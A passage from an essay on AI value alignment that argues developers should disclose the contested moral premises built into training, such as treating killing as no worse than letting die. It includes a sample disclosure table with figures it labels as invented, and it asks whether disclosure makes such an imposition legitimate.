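A premise is contested if at least one serious moral theory rejects it. The people affected include the engineer as well as the officer who typed the question, and they can learn of the premise only if they can find and understand the relevant material with reasonable effort. A premise can be hidden without anyone intending to hide it. A developer that trains a model on raters' preferences may never have written down its moral premises, and *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* notes that the norms implicit in such training remain largely invisible to the public.

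By this definition, a release note can be true and prominent but still covert. A developer that writes "We reduced omission bias by 35 percentage points" discloses that the model changed, but presents the disputed premise as though it were part of the measurement. Writing "We assumed that killing is no worse than letting die" would show readers the premise they might reject. A developer that measures the pattern and keeps it because it thinks killing is worse should be equally open about that premise. A developer that has never looked for the pattern has not relied on a premise about it, though it may be negligent.

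### What a disclosure should contain

The definition determines most of what a developer should disclose. The developer should describe the pattern and how it was tested for, because readers cannot question a correction they don't know about. It should also state the norm that makes the pattern an error and name the theories that reject that norm. Readers need to know the target too, since a norm of consistency would not show which outcome the developer wanted. They also need the rates before and after training, because the target doesn't show what the training achieved. Anyone who objects also needs to know who made the decision.

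Beltoft and colleagues ask for similar things in a model's constitution, including a source for each provision, a statement of who wrote it and for whom, and no silent edits. Their practice of recording minority positions is worth copying because it shows which objections the developer heard. A short disclosure might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Item | Sample disclosure |
|---|---|
| Pattern | We tested 400 pairs of dilemmas in which saving several people means killing one. The model often advised against intervening in both versions. |
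| Norm | We assumed that killing is no worse than letting die in these cases. Utilitarians accept this. Most deontologists reject it. |
| Target | The model should favour the outcome with fewer deaths, whether or not that requires action. |
| Rates before training | Inaction twice, 41%. Action twice, 3%. Fewer deaths both times, 30%. The one person spared both times, 26%. No refusals. |
| Rates after training | Inaction twice, 6%. Action twice, 5%. Fewer deaths both times, 71%. The one person spared both times, 18%. No refusals. |
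| Who decided | Our model policy group voted five to two for the change, and the chief executive approved it. The two dissenters thought that a model should never recommend killing someone who poses no threat. Send objections to the group. |

The model in this example consistently spared the one person in 26 per cent of pairs before training and in 18 per cent afterwards. The training therefore reversed or unsettled some advice that was already consistent, which a deontologist would want to know.

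A developer could publish this in the model's system card, the detailed report that often accompanies a release. Anthropic promises in the preface to its constitution to be open, for example in system cards, about ways Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. That promise covers failures to reach a target. The sample goes further by disclosing the contested premise behind the target. But few sailors read system cards, so the shipowner would have to explain the rule to the crew before they sail.

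### Whether disclosure makes an imposition legitimate

An employer who announces an unfair rule is being honest, but the rule is still unfair. The engineer could read the whole disclosure and still reasonably ask what gave a software company the right to decide when someone may kill her. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's own decision-making processes the final authority, above the businesses and people who use the model. Publishing that arrangement does not justify it. Disclosure also does not remove the model's influence, since people follow a chatbot's moral advice even when they know where it comes from.

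The objection is correct, because disclosure answers only the accusation of secrecy. Beltoft and colleagues, following Habermas, hold that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion, and a company cannot meet that standard by writing a better document.

On a ship, though, the people affected might agree. Before the voyage, none of the six knows who will be in the passage. If each is equally likely to be there, each has a one-in-six chance of dying in such a fire if the policy is to flood the passage, and a five-in-six chance if it is not. All six could accept flooding, including those who think killing is worse than letting die. But if the engineer works beside that passage every day, she bears most of the risk and has good reason to object. She might ask for a second exit or a different rule. She can't do either if nobody has told her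 about the rule, so disclosure is necessary for her consent but doesn't replace it.

A public chatbot's developer has no crew to consult. Legislators could try to decide for everyone, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values raises First Amendment problems in the United States. A developer with so little authority over the people it affects has a reason to influence them no more than the situation requires. When there is time to think, its model can set out the competing verdicts and recommend one only if the user asks.
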